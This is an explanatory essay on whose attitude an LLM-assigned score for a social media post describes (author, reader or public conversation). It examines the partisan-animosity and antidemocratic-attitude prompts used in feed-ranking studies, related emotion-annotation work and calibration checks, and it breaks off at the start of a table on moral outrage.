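# Author, reader or bystander: whom a post's score on a social-science scale is about

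## From a questionnaire about people to a score for a post

Social scientists measure attitudes with questionnaires. An attitude such as partisan animosity, roughly dislike of the people who support an opposing party, is a construct, which means nobody can observe it directly. Researchers therefore ask questions whose answers should depend on the attitude and combine the answers into a score. In recent years, some researchers have rewritten these survey questions as instructions for a large language model, which scores every post in a social media feed for partisan animosity or a related attitude. The feed then shows people more or less of a post depending on its score. A survey score describes the person who answered the questions, but it is much less obvious whose attitude a post's score describes, if anybody's.

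### How a person gets a score

A person-level scale is a questionnaire whose answers combine into a score for the person who gave them. The simplest kind has one question, such as a feeling thermometer, which asks respondents to rate their warmth toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If a Republican gives Democrats a 20, a researcher who wants higher numbers to mean more animosity subtracts the 20 from 100 and records an 80.

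To score a longer scale, the researcher turns each answer into a number, reverses the items on which a high answer means less of the attitude, and adds or averages the results. Several items usually measure an attitude better than one, because each answer is also affected by unrelated things, such as a misread word or a bad morning, and these effects tend to cancel over many items.

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scale for use on posts from a political science experiment in which Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 interventions on 32,059 people. The scale, called antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA), has eight variables. One is partisan animosity. Three measure how far people will support undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates or violence when their own party stands to gain.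 The other four are resistance to the parties working together, distrust of people in general (social distrust), reluctance to have personal contact with the other side (social distance), and a tendency to doubt facts that suit the other party. The items are ordinary survey questions. For social distance, respondents say how comfortable they are having close personal friends from the other party. For undemocratic practices, they say whether their own party should refuse to accept elections it loses. For social distrust, they say whether most people can be trusted, with no mention of party.

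Each of these questions needs a respondent who understands it, consults her own feelings or beliefs and picks an answer. A post has an author and may have readers, any of whom could fill in a feeling thermometer, but the text itself can't. So whoever scores a post for partisan animosity has answered a different question from the one on the survey, and it is worth finding out which.

### How a post gets a score

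A content-level score is a number that a human or machine gives a post for how much of a construct it shows. Jia and colleagues began with human ratings. Two members of the team rated 405 political Facebook posts on each of the eight variables, from 1 (no presence) to 3 (strong presence), and added up the ratings to give each post a total between 8 and 24. The two raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

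The researchers then applied the same coding scheme with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Each prompt contained a post and an instruction describing one variable and the rating scale, and the model returned a rating. The researchers again summed the eight ratings for each post. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning that the researchers did not first train the model on posts that people had already scored. GPT-4's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.75 on Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items.

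Most ranking algorithms order posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, clicks and comments. Jia and colleagues used each post's score to change the feed, and tried three versions: one moved high-scoring posts to the bottom, one blurred them behind a content warning, and one replaced them with pro-democratic posts. In the first version, the AAPA score is the optimisation target instead of engagement, meaning the quantity that engineers build a ranking system to raise or lower.

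The researchers wanted to evaluate posts, and they point out that Voelkel and colleagues had evaluated people. They therefore chose to rate each post by how far it would promote the attitude in its audience, which was a sensible choice, though not the only one available. The study also uses one name for two quantities. "Partisan animosity" is both the rating of 1 to 3 that a rater gives a post and what participants reported on a feeling thermometer after scrolling through 60 posts. Whether the first predicts the second has to be tested, and can't be assumed from the shared name.

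### Three people the number might be about

A score's referent is the person or thing the score is about. On a survey, the referent is the respondent, though people rarely say so. A post's score has at least three possible referents.

Under the author reading, a high score means that the post's author probably dislikes the other party. Under the reader reading, it predicts that people who see the post will feel colder toward some party than they would have felt without it. The environment reading treats the score as a description of public conversation. It makes little sense for a single post, but the sum of many posts' scores describes how hostile the conversation is.

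A bystander is anyone affected by what public talk is like, whether or not they chose to be and whether or not a given post was addressed to them or reached them. This includes the people a post is about. For example, a poll worker whom strangers accuse of fraud in ten thousand posts may have no social media account, but the posts still change how her neighbours treat her. Bystanders are not a separate group of people, since someone who reads one post is a bystander to all the others.

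The rater is the measuring instrument, a separate role from author, reader and bystander. This is easy to remember when the rater is a language model, since nobody supposes that the score measures GPT-4's own warmth toward Republicans. Human raters cause more confusion because they read the posts, so their ratings can be mistaken for readers' reactions. An expert who marks a post "strong animosity" under a codebook is reporting a judgement about the post, and her own feelings toward either party may not have changed. The roles can coincide, as when a platform asks its users how a post made them feel and those users are readers rating themselves. Since raters are the instrument, high agreement between them shows that the instrument gives consistent results, but not whom the score is about. Two raters can agree perfectly on a number while one takes it to be about the author and the other takes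 it to be about the audience.

The author reading needs to be divided further. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) study posts that combine text and pictures, and they separate the emotion an author felt, the emotion the author put into the post, and the emotion readers think the author had. (What readers themselves feel falls under the reader reading.) Researchers who build emotion datasets commonly have third parties label the posts as a substitute for asking the authors, but Bagdon and colleagues find that readers only partly reconstruct the authors' own answers. They study emotions such as joy and fear, so the size of the gap may not carry over to political attitudes, but the distinction still applies. A rater who works from the text alone sees what the author expressed, and the rating records a perceived state, so a claim about what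 the author felt requires a further inference.

### Three posts

Some invented posts make the differences easier to see.

- Post A, from the official account of a political campaign: "THE CIRCUS CALLED THE OTHER PARTY. THEY CAN KEEP THE CROOKS BUT IT WANTS ITS CLOWNS BACK."
- Post B, from a voter: "I was in line to vote this morning when a man in the other party's hat told me he knew which car was mine and I should go home. I am shaking, I am so angry. Nobody should have to go through that to vote."
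- Post C, from a local commentator: "Where the other party's candidates finish ahead in November, the county boards should decline to certify the result. I think that is the responsible course."

The amount of partisan animosity in Post A depends on whom the score is about. The post may be very weak evidence of its author's animosity. A campaign account may have several people behind it, and whoever wrote the joke did so because such jokes get shared. She might have close friends in the other party and rate that party at 60 on a feeling thermometer. The effect on readers depends on who they are. Supporters have seen many such jokes and may not change their views, while members of the other party have just been called clowns and may well feel colder toward the party that posted it. As a contribution to public talk, the post is plainly an insult, and on the environment reading we can count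 it as one without knowing what anyone felt.

Post B is harder to score. Its author is furious, so a rater who goes by emotional intensity will give it a high number. But she is angry at a man who threatened her, and she makes no general claim about his party. We would have to ask her whether she dislikes the other party. Readers on her side could still come away thinking worse of the other party's voters, perhaps much worse than a joke about clowns would make them think, because she is reporting something that happened. The post could therefore be weak evidence of animosity in its author and a strong cause of it in its readers. For the environment, the score depends on whether an account of intimidation counts as hostile talk or as talk about hostility. If it counts as hostile, public conversation will look worse the more often people report being threatened, and a feed that suppresses "hostile"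 posts will hide those reports from bystanders, including other voters in the same line, who would probably want to know about the threat.

Post C shows almost no animosity on its surface. Its author is calm, insults nobody, and might give the other party a lukewarm 50. The post does express support for an undemocratic practice, but that is a separate variable in AAPA, so a rater who looks only for partisan animosity could reasonably pass over it. The post might still increase animosity among its readers, because people whose votes it proposes to set aside have cause for alarm, and that alarm can turn into dislike of the side the proposal came from. The same people are bystanders even if they never see the post, since they have a stake in whether refusing to certify an election becomes a normal thing to suggest.

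Nobody has measured any of this, and a reader may disagree with particular guesses. But the answer for a post's author can change while the answers for its readers and the environment stay the same, and vice versa, so a single number could be right about all three only by luck.

### The same problem in content analysis

Researchers faced this question long before social media feeds, in content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of what texts contain. They have always had to say what their counts were evidence of. Macnamara's *Content analysis* reports that Bernard Berelson, surveying the method in 1952, listed five purposes: describing the substance of messages, describing their form, inferring things about the people who produce them, inferring things about their audiences, and predicting their effects on those audiences. In 1969, Ole Holsti reduced the uses to three groups: inferring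 something about a text's causes, describing its characteristics, and inferring something about its effects.

The author reading is an inference about what caused a post, and the reader reading is an inference about its effects. The environment reading fits less neatly, because it starts by describing what posts contain in total, then adds a claim that those posts represent public talk as a whole. It doesn't go on to infer the values of the society that produced the texts, as content analysts have often wanted to do. Macnamara sets that backward-looking tradition, which he takes from Shoemaker and Reese, beside a forward-looking one concerned with effects. A feed full of contempt doesn't show that the country is equally full of contempt, because that is a further question about authors, and most of the country may not be posting.

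In *Content Analysis*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s, Riley and Stoll warn that analysts often fail to ask what a frequency count refers to. It might refer to how intensely one individual holds an attitude, how widely several individuals share it, or the calculated impact of repetition on an audience. In one of their examples, Osgood and Walker compared suicide letters with ordinary letters on 16 measures to learn about the writers' state. The suicide letters differed from ordinary ones mostly as predicted, but the results were less clear when the comparison was with simulated suicide notes, written by people who were not in that state. This was an early warning about treating a score as a measure of the author, and Post A raises the same problem as the simulated notes. In another example, Schneider and Dornbusch classified 46 popular religious books paragraph by paragraph and tracked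 their themes over 80 years to learn about American culture, not the psychology of any single author.

Riley and Stoll conclude that the text alone cannot support such interpretations. Interpreting a suicide letter requires establishing whether its writer was suicidal, and claims about the appeal of propaganda need to be checked against how audiences respond. An online course text, also titled *Content Analysis*, gives an example closer to social media, in which a study finds that news coverage of a minority group is overwhelmingly negative. The finding describes the coverage but does not show that the journalists were biased or that audiences became prejudiced. Those claims would require surveys of journalists or experiments on audiences.

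### What "valid" can apply to

When a test score could mean several things, psychologists and educational researchers judge the validity of each interpretation, not of the test itself. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. The 2014 edition states: "It is incorrect to use the unqualified phrase 'the validity of the test.'" For example, a mathematics test may be a good guide to which course a student should take next, but evidence for that use does not justify judging her teacher by her score.

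Some measurement theorists object that this definition mixes what a score means with whether anyone should use it. The objection has some merit, but it matters little here because the author, reader and environment readings differ in meaning however the score is used.

Validation means gathering evidence that a score supports the particular claim someone makes with it. A content-level score therefore can't be judged valid or invalid until that claim is fully stated. The handbook adds that strong evidence for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need for evidence on the other parts. A correlation of 0.75 between GPT-4 and two trained coders is good evidence that the model can stand in for the coders, but it is not evidence of what the coders' ratings show about authors, readers or public talk.

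The handbook also requires the developer of a test to supply evidence for the interpretations the developer intends, and a user who proposes a different interpretation to supply evidence for that one. Jia and colleagues built their score to estimate what a post does to its audience. If a platform used it to list hostile accounts, it would be switching to the author reading, and the list could include the voter who wrote Post B. The platform would then need evidence about authors, which an experiment on readers cannot provide.

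## Finding and fixing the person a score refers to

A platform can gather the right evidence for a score only after someone has worked out whom the score is about. The score's developers may have stated whom they meant to measure, but the scoring may since have departed from that intention. Four places are worth checking to see whether the answer is the same in each.

1. The stated definition. Look for whoever is supposed to have the attitude, which could be a person, an audience or "the post".
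2. The prompt or codebook. Look for the features that raise the number, because a rater who follows the rules will count those features whatever the definition above them.
3. The instruction to human raters, including anything the researchers told them in training. Raters may have judged the writer, imagined a reader, reported their own reactions or simply looked for certain words.
4. The outcome that the researchers offer as proof. If readers' answers changed, the proof is about readers.

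Where the four disagree, the prompt or codebook determines what the score measures, and the outcome determines what anyone has shown about it. The stated definition matters least, although it is the easiest to quote.

### The partisan-animosity score

Jia and colleagues published their full prompts, so their score is a good one to check. They started from political scientists' definition of partisan animosity, "dislike for opposing partisans", which only a person can feel. For posts, they instead rated the likely effect on the audience, so by their account the score is about the reader.

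In the prompt, by contrast, the researchers ask GPT-4 to rate "the following message's partisan animosity" and repeat the definition about dislike, without mentioning an audience. They tell GPT-4 to look for two factors, partisan name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post gets a 1 if it has neither, a 2 if it has one, and a 3 if it has both. Both factors are features of the wording, so a rater can spot them without thinking about the author or any reader.

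The two human raters had written the coding scheme themselves and added "emotion or exaggeration" in the process. The prompts follow the same scheme, so by its rules the humans were also counting name-calling and emotion. They knew that the aim was to estimate an effect on the audience and may well have kept it in mind, but the rules did not require them to.

The researchers' evidence came from readers. People who saw a feed with the high-scoring posts at the bottom reported less partisan animosity afterwards than people who saw a feed ranked by engagement.

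The definition and the evidence concern readers, while the score counts features of a text. Such a score can in principle be used to predict something about readers, as doctors use blood pressure to predict strokes. But the survey scale's good reputation doesn't support that prediction, because the features that raise a post's score don't appear on the survey, so the only support comes from the experiment.

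The three invented posts from the previous section show what the prompt measures. Post A, the campaign's joke about crooks and clowns, gets a 3 because it has name-calling and exaggeration. Post B, by the voter a man threatened in the queue, gets a 2 because she is shaking and angry but calls nobody names. Post C, the calm proposal that county boards should refuse to certify the other party's wins, gets a 1. This ranking is correct for how heated the posts are, but much less convincing for their effect on readers, since Post B could easily affect them more than Post A.

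Jia and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, cautioning that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that their approach may lack nuance with such posts. They recommend balancing several values instead of relying on one. This would help less with the AAPA score, because most of its other values also depend on how heated a post is, as the remaining prompts show.

### A rule with no place for calm support

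The GPT-4 prompt for support for undemocratic practices has three factors: whether the post supports such a practice, whether it contains partisan name-calling, and whether it contains emotion or exaggeration. The prompt includes rules for only some combinations of these factors.

| Does the post support an undemocratic practice? | Name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration | Rating |
|---|---|---|
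| No | Neither | 1 |
| No | One or both | 2 |
| Yes | Neither | No rule |
| Yes | Only one | No rule |
| Yes | Both | 3 |

Post C falls in the third row. It recommends refusing to certify election results, and the prompt lists challenging the legitimacy of election results as an undemocratic practice, so the post clearly supports one. But the rules don't cover a post that does so calmly and politely. A rater has to decide how to score it, and someone who sees only the final number can't tell how the rater decided. Posts A and B support no undemocratic practice, but each gets a 2 for its heated tone. The prompt for partisan violence has the same rule, so the voter in Post B, who was complaining about a threat of violence, also gets a 2 for supporting partisan violence.

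Survey respondents don't have this difficulty. Jia and colleagues measured this attitude by asking participants how far they agreed with four statements adapted from Voelkel and colleagues. The statements were that the respondent's own party should close polling stations in areas that support the other side, that its governors should ignore unfavourable rulings from judges appointed by the other side, that its governors should prosecute journalists who accuse the party's politicians of misconduct without revealing sources, and that the party should not accept the results of elections it loses. Someone who agrees with all four scores at the top of the scale, even if she is in a good mood.

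People who want to write better prompts should go back to items like these, but they should be careful where they copy them from. In Jia and colleagues' summary table, three of the example items seem to be in the wrong rows, so a prompt that copied the table row by row would measure the wrong thing for all three. The question about whether most people can be trusted is listed beside opposition to bipartisan cooperation, the one about having close friends in the other party beside social distrust, and the one about elected representatives working together beside social distance.

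In the prompt for undemocratic candidates, the rule runs the opposite way. Calm support gets a 2, and no rule covers heated posts that express no support. The prompts for opposition to bipartisanship and for social distrust list the same factors: name-calling or terms that reduce trust, and emotion or exaggeration. A rater who follows these factors must give every post the same rating on both scales, even though a person can trust strangers and still want her party to refuse all compromise.

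"Emotion or exaggeration" appears in all eight prompts, which matters because the researchers add up the eight ratings. A literal-minded rater would give Post B at least a 2 on six of the variables for its emotion alone. Its total would be at least 14 out of 24, even with a 1 on the other two variables, for which the rules are incomplete. Post C would get a 1 on most variables, a 2 for taking a political stance on a controversial issue, and between 1 and 3 for undemocratic practices. Its total would be 9 to 11, though a rater who found trust-reducing terms in it might add up to three points. A feed that moves high scores to the bottom would then place Post B, which reports intimidation, below Post C, which proposes disregarding an election.

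### What the agreement figures cover

GPT-4 may not read its instructions so literally, and the agreement figures below, all Krippendorff's alpha, give some idea of what it did. The comparison with GPT-4 uses 200 posts that the researchers set aside while refining the prompts.

| Variable | Two human coders | GPT-4 and the human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.889 | 0.806 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.798 | near 0 |
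| Support for partisan violence | 0.697 | 0.730 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.798 | 0.321 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 0.810 | 0.689 |
| Social distrust | 0.775 | 0.608 |
| Social distance | 0.807 | 0.685 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 0.756 | 0.507 |
| Total | 0.895 | 0.778 |

The coders' 0.895 on the total is good evidence that two people who know the scheme well will apply it in nearly the same way, but weaker evidence that people new to it would, since these two coders wrote the scheme. GPT-4's totals correlated with the coders' at 0.75 and were off by 1.2 points on average.

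None of this shows whom the score is about. If the researchers had kept all the rules but called their first variable "heated partisan language", "hostility of the author" or "likely harm to readers", the coders and GPT-4 would have looked for the same name-calling and emotion, and the figures should have been much the same.

Agreement figures can, however, reveal that two raters used different rules. On undemocratic practices, the coders rated 99% of the test posts 1. GPT-4 matched them on only 72.5%, so it must have given a higher rating to about a quarter of the posts in which the coders had found nothing. Jia and colleagues attribute this to rarity, because it is hard to calibrate a model on something that almost never occurs. Another possible explanation is the written rule, which assigns a 2 to any heated post that supports no undemocratic practice. Heated posts were common in the sample,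 and GPT-4 may have followed the rule while the coders looked for actual support. If so, the coders used a better measure than the one in the prompt.

The disagreement is hard to see in the total, because a variable that coders nearly always scored as 1 does little to separate one post from another. That was tolerable for Jia and colleagues, who ranked posts by the total. But a platform that used the variable alone, perhaps to find posts like Post C, would have a score that agreed with people no better than chance.

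### Counting what a post expresses

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the prompts for an experiment on people's own feeds on X (formerly Twitter). It asks GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, whether a message "expresses" each of the eight variables. Each yes adds one point, and a post with at least four points counts as AAPA.

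This question is clearer, because a post can express dislike but can't feel it. The rules that rewarded heated language are also gone. Post C should now get its point for supporting an undemocratic practice, and Post B should get few points or none. The researchers do bring back effects on readers in one place. In their prompt for social distance, they ask what messages express, but then add that messages that "increase social distance" may contain terms that increase distrust or hate. An author can express a wish to avoid the other party without making anyone else want to avoid it, so a rater has to answer two questions with one yes or no.

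Piccardi and colleagues found that partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tended to occur together. Support for undemocratic practices, for violence and for undemocratic candidates also tended to occur together, while opposition to bipartisanship stood apart from both groups. Because the threshold is four factors, a contemptuous post can reach it through the first group alone, even if it contains nothing against democracy. A post that endorses all three factors in the second group, and no others, falls one short. Post C would need three more factors before the experimenters' software moved it.

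Piccardi and colleagues cite the agreement in the earlier study as evidence that their scorer is accurate. That study did test GPT-3.5, which ranked posts about as well as GPT-4 (a correlation of 0.76 with the coders), but the test used Facebook posts and the old prompts, which had a three-point scale and rules about heat. Changing "the message's animosity" to "express animosity" changes the measurement, so the new version needs its own comparison with human raters. The software also records a factor as absent if the model takes longer than eight seconds to answer, so a zero can mean either that the post lacked the factor or that the model didn't answer in time.

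The experiment again measured a change in readers, who rated their warmth toward the other party. So Piccardi and colleagues made the definition and the prompt consistent with each other, but the experiment is still needed to show how what a post expresses affects a reader.

### One survey item in three wordings

To fix whom a score refers to, the researcher has to state this in both the question and its accompanying instruction. The table shows one of the four survey statements, that a party should not accept the results of elections it loses, reworded for each reading.

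| Referent | Question | Instruction to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Author | How likely is it that the person who wrote this post thinks their party should refuse to accept elections it loses? | Judge the person's view and not the tone. Answer "cannot tell" if the post is a joke or a quotation, or if it comes from an organisation's account. |
| Reader | Suppose a supporter of the author's party sees this post. Will she agree more, less or equally with refusing to accept lost elections, compared with not having seen it? | Predict that reader's answer and not your own. Then answer again for a supporter of the other party. |
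| Environment | Does this post present refusing to accept a lost election as an acceptable thing for a party to do? | Judge what the post puts in front of the public. Ignore whether the author is sincere and how people might react. Answer "no" if the post only reports or criticises such a refusal. |

Post C probably gets "likely" for its author and certainly gets "yes" for the environment. For readers, the answer could differ by party, since some of the commentator's allies may come to accept the idea while the people whose votes are at stake become more committed to certifying results. Post B gets "cannot tell" for its author and "no" for the environment. But a reader on her side might conclude from her story that the election was unfair and become more willing to reject the result, so the answer for readers could be "more". These answers don't contradict one another because the questions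 are different.

The three questions also need different answer scales. The author question is about a level, from very unlikely to very likely. The reader question is about a change, so its scale needs a midpoint for no effect and a negative side for posts that weaken the attitude. The 1-to-3 scale has no negative side, so a post that made readers much warmer toward the other party would get the same 1 as an unrelated post, such as a recipe. The environment question is about the post's content. Combining the answers for many posts into a claim about public talk takes a separate step, for which researchers who study groups use composition models, explicit rules for building a group's score from individual ones.

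The reader question specifies a particular reader because the effect on "the audience" is too vague to predict. A post that pleases one party's supporters and frightens the other's may have no average effect. If the platform wants to measure heated language, raters can score it as a separate item so that it doesn't raise the rating for support. Whatever the rules are, the researcher can take ten minutes to list every combination of factors and check that each one leads to exactly one rating. Doing this for the undemocratic-practices prompt would have exposed the gap before anyone ran the prompt.

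Human raters and the language model should get the same wording. Otherwise, a comparison between them mixes the effect of the wording with the difference between the raters and the model. The first version then needs authors' self-reports as evidence, the second needs an experiment on readers, and the third needs a defensible sample of posts.

### Whether raters respond to the wording

Three wordings are useful only if each leads raters to do something different. Emotion researchers tested something close to this years before language models did much of the labelling. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EMOBANK*, describe a corpus they first released in 2017. Crowdworkers rated about 10,000 English sentences from headlines, blogs, essays, fiction, letters, newspapers and travel guides. Five workers rated each sentence from the writer's perspective, and in a separate task five rated it from the reader's.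 Both groups used the same five-point scales, which ran from unhappy to happy, calm to excited, and controlled to in control.

In the writer task, workers rated the feeling the author expresses, which a note in brackets explained as "how does he or she feel while writing it?" In the reader task, workers imagined how people would react on average, setting aside their own opinions and experiences.

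The wording affected the ratings, which were further from the neutral midpoint in the reader task. Individual workers also correlated slightly better with the average rating there (0.634, against 0.605 in the writer task), although their ratings differed from it by more (0.386 of a scale point, against 0.335). Buechel and Hahn link this larger error to emotional intensity. The two tasks tended to differ most in error on the sentences where they differed most in intensity, and where intensity was equal, the error was equal on average. Buechel and Hahn conclude that the reader perspective is better.

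That conclusion is reasonable for someone who needs consistent, vivid labels to train a model. But Buechel and Hahn compared workers with one another, not with anyone's reported feelings, so their results don't show that the reader ratings are closer to the truth about readers. Even if they were, that wouldn't be a reason to use the reader wording for a claim about authors, because those ratings are about readers.

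The instructions would also fail the four-place check. The writer task treats what the author expresses and what the author feels as the same thing, so a worker who thinks a miserable person wrote a cheerful letter has no way to answer. Buechel and Hahn also gave hints for the writer task but not the reader task. According to the hints, capital letters, exclamation marks and swearing often indicate excitement, and sentences in the past tense or third person tend to express fairly neutral feelings. A worker who followed them would have scored punctuation and grammar, much as the AAPA coders scored name-calling, and would have rated the staff member who typed Post A in capitals as very excited. The hints may therefore account for some of the difference between the two sets of ratings. Anyone who repeats the comparison with the three wordings above should keep everything but the referent as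 similar as possible.

"What would a reader feel?" can also mean two things. *GoodNewsEveryone* (Bostan, Kim and Klinger, 2019) collected labels for 5,000 news headlines in two rounds. In the first, annotators predicted whether a headline would stir up an emotion in readers. In the second, they reported the emotions they had felt while reading it. A self-report is better evidence about a reaction, but only about the reaction of someone paid to read headlines. A language model can make the prediction but has no reaction of the relevant kind to report, so a platform that replaces human raters with a model should check which of the two it was collecting before.

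### A label for each person in the text

In the second round, Bostan and colleagues also asked who was feeling the headline's main emotion and whom it was directed at. One of their examples is a headline about a couple who infuriated officials by landing a helicopter in a nature reserve. The officials feel the anger, and the couple are its target. A program that only looked for emotional words would detect anger in the headline but not identify who felt it. If the headline had mentioned "a cheerful couple", the program would also have detected joy, and might have attributed some of it to the officials.

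Wegge, Troiano and colleagues (2022), in *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction*, measured how much worse predictions get when a model ignores whose emotions it is predicting. They used 720 short descriptions of events, such as a writer feeling bad for not having been there for someone. Annotators had labelled the emotions of the writer and of every other person involved, 1,329 people in all. Wegge and colleagues trained one model to predict the emotions of a single person, marked in the text. They trained a second model to predict one set of emotions for the whole text, then assigned that set to everyone in it.

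They scored both models on F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 100. The person-by-person model reached 64 and the whole-text model 53. Both found nearly the same share of the true emotions (78% and 79%), but 55% of the person-by-person model's labels were correct, against 40% of the whole-text model's. The whole-text model identified roughly which emotions were present but assigned them to the wrong people. The largest gain, 20 points, was for "no emotion", which makes sense because a model that can't separate people assigns everyone else's emotions to a bystander who feels nothing. The test set had only 108 texts, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

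Post B is a text of this kind. It contains some partisan animosity, which comes from the man in the other party's hat, who threatened the author, a stranger to him, at a polling place. She is angry at him. A single score for the whole post can't separate his animosity from her anger, and a platform that took the score to be about the author would attribute his hostility to her. With a label for each person, the platform could record his hostility toward her and her anger at him, and nothing yet about how she regards his party.

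This method covers the people in a text, including the writer, but not its readers. The labels come from annotators who read the descriptions, so they record the states annotators perceived rather than what the people described actually felt.

### Scores from similarity to a questionnaire

Some researchers compare a text directly with the questionnaire, without instructing a rater. In this method, called contextualized construct representation, a language model turns the text and each questionnaire item into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. The text's score is the average similarity between its embedding and those of the items.

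*Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (2026) applies a method of this type to historical documents, with 25 questionnaire items for honor and 11 each for individualism and collectivism, all adapted into Ottoman Turkish. For a document D and a set of items Q, the score is

$$Score(D,Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} Score(D,q)$$

where Score(D,q) is the document's similarity to a single item q, and |Q| is the number of items.

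A plain average can mislead because a text can resemble a statement while rejecting it. "A party should never refuse to accept an election it lost" shares its subject and nearly all its words with the survey item it contradicts. The Ottoman study therefore includes a contrast version. For each item, the researchers add five sentences that agree with it and five that oppose it, then subtract a text's average similarity to the opposing sentences from its average similarity to the agreeing ones. As an invented example, suppose Post C has an average similarity of 0.70 to the agreeing sentences and 0.58 to the opposing ones, while an editorial condemning Post C has 0.68 and 0.74. Their plain similarity scores, 0.70 and 0.68, are almost equal, but their contrast scores are 0.12 and −0.06.

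Contrast helps to establish which position a text takes, but it doesn't identify who holds that position. A questionnaire item describes the respondent because the respondent answers it. When a researcher compares texts with the item instead, nobody answers it, and its "I" or "my party" no longer refers to anyone. In a court register, a sentence that resembles an item about honor might reflect the views of a litigant, a witness or the clerk who wrote it down, or it might be a legal formula that reflects nobody's views. On the four-place check, the definition concerns people, the items take the place of the prompt, and there is no instruction to raters. Only the outcome can then establish whom the score refers to, and without an outcome the score measures only how closely the text resembles the items.

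Even the resemblance needs checking. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026), which is about using AI to write new questionnaire items, lists several reasons why an item might resemble a construct. The item might name the construct, describe a behaviour that indicates it, repeat words from its definition or merely have the same evaluative tone. The last reason is the AAPA problem again, because an angry post about parking might resemble an angry post about Democrats. The paper recommends checking whether a text is closer to the intended construct than to a plausible alternative, and whether the answer stays the same with a different embedding model. A researcher could compare Post C's similarity to the items on undemocratic practices with its similarity to items on social distrust and to neutral sentences about how counties certify elections.

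There is also no natural cut-off for deciding that a text is similar enough. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes work in which Wulff and Mata compared questionnaire items with construct labels across 459 psychological scales, to find scales that measure the same thing under different names or different things under similar names. The results looked plausible, but the cut-off for calling a scale a problem case remained largely arbitrary. A platform's rule that every post above 0.6 is hostile is similarly arbitrary, unless the platform has tied the 0.6 to something outside the embeddings. Using "partisan animosity" for both people and posts is a fair example of the jingle fallacy, which is using one name for different things.

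### Ranking by values

Engineers can also build a feed around values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a set of basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, that people in many cultures rank in different orders, and a questionnaire can show how a person ranks them. Piccardi and colleagues asked about personal values in the survey before their experiment, and the answers described the respondents themselves. A value-based feed would add a second set of scores, for how strongly each post expresses each value, and would show users more posts that score highly on the values they rank first.

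The formula then combines the user's weights, which are about the user, with the posts' scores, which could be about the author's priorities, the values a post appeals to, or the values it would strengthen in a reader. These can differ widely, as Post B shows. Its author clearly cares about security, since she is upset at having lost it. The post depicts a place where voters are not secure, and it might leave a reader feeling less safe. A user who ranks security first might want to see the post because it concerns something she values, or might want never to see anything like it, and her questionnaire answers don't show which. The builder of the feed would have to ask her what she wants to read rather than what she values, and then write the prompt for posts to match.

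## Testing a score as evidence about the author

Under the author reading, a platform uses a post's score to estimate what the author would say about herself if asked. To test the estimate, researchers take a sample of posts, ask each author the survey question, and compare the answers with the scores that raters or a model gave the posts.

The sample should include low-scoring posts as well as high-scoring ones, to show how many authors with the attitude the score misses. Authors and raters should also use the same answer scale, so that a 5 means the same thing from both. The best time to ask authors depends on the construct. Outrage can fade within hours, so the author should report it soon after posting. Dislike of a party is probably steadier, and asking a few days later may even be better, because someone who has just written an angry post may rate the other party lower than usual.

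Authors' reports can also be wrong, because people misremember and some give the answer that makes them look good. But if the claim is that an author would score high on a survey of partisan animosity, it is about her survey answers, even if they are inaccurate. A claim about what she really feels goes further, and her report is only the best evidence available for it.

### Why a perfect correlation isn't enough

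Suppose five authors report how outraged they were when they posted, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very), and two teams of raters use the same scale to estimate each author's outrage from the posts.

| Author | Own report | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Correlation with own report | | 1 | 0 |

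Team A's ratings are all 0.6 higher than the authors' reports. They correlate perfectly with the reports, because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation, but all five are wrong. Team B has the right average but can't tell who was outraged. It gives a 5 to the author who reported a 2, and a 2 to the author who reported a 5.

A score is calibrated if people whose posts score 5 report 5 on average, and likewise for every other score. Neither team's scores are calibrated. Researchers need to check the correlation to find the problem with Team B's scores, and compare the average score with the average report to find the problem with Team A's. They should also plot the reports against the scores, since raters can score calm authors accurately and angry ones far too high.

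Team A's error does no harm if a platform only wants to rank authors, but it matters if the platform uses a cut-off. If everyone who scores above 4.5 is treated as outraged, that includes Author 3, who reported a 4. The error also matters for estimating how outraged people are in general. Researchers can subtract a constant error once they have measured it, but real errors tend to vary from post to post.

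### Outrage on Twitter

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, ran this kind of test on moral outrage, which they define as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral violation. In 2020 they searched Twitter for posts about heated topics in American politics, such as Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court. A classifier picked out tweets it rated at least 95% likely to express outrage and others it rated at most 5% likely. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, the researchers messaged its author to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing it, from 1 to 7. Later, Democrats and Republicans recruited online saw the tweets without names or profile pictures and rated each author's outrage and happiness on the same scale.

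| Study | Authors | Observers | Outrage: observers minus authors (95% confidence interval) | Happiness: observers minus authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
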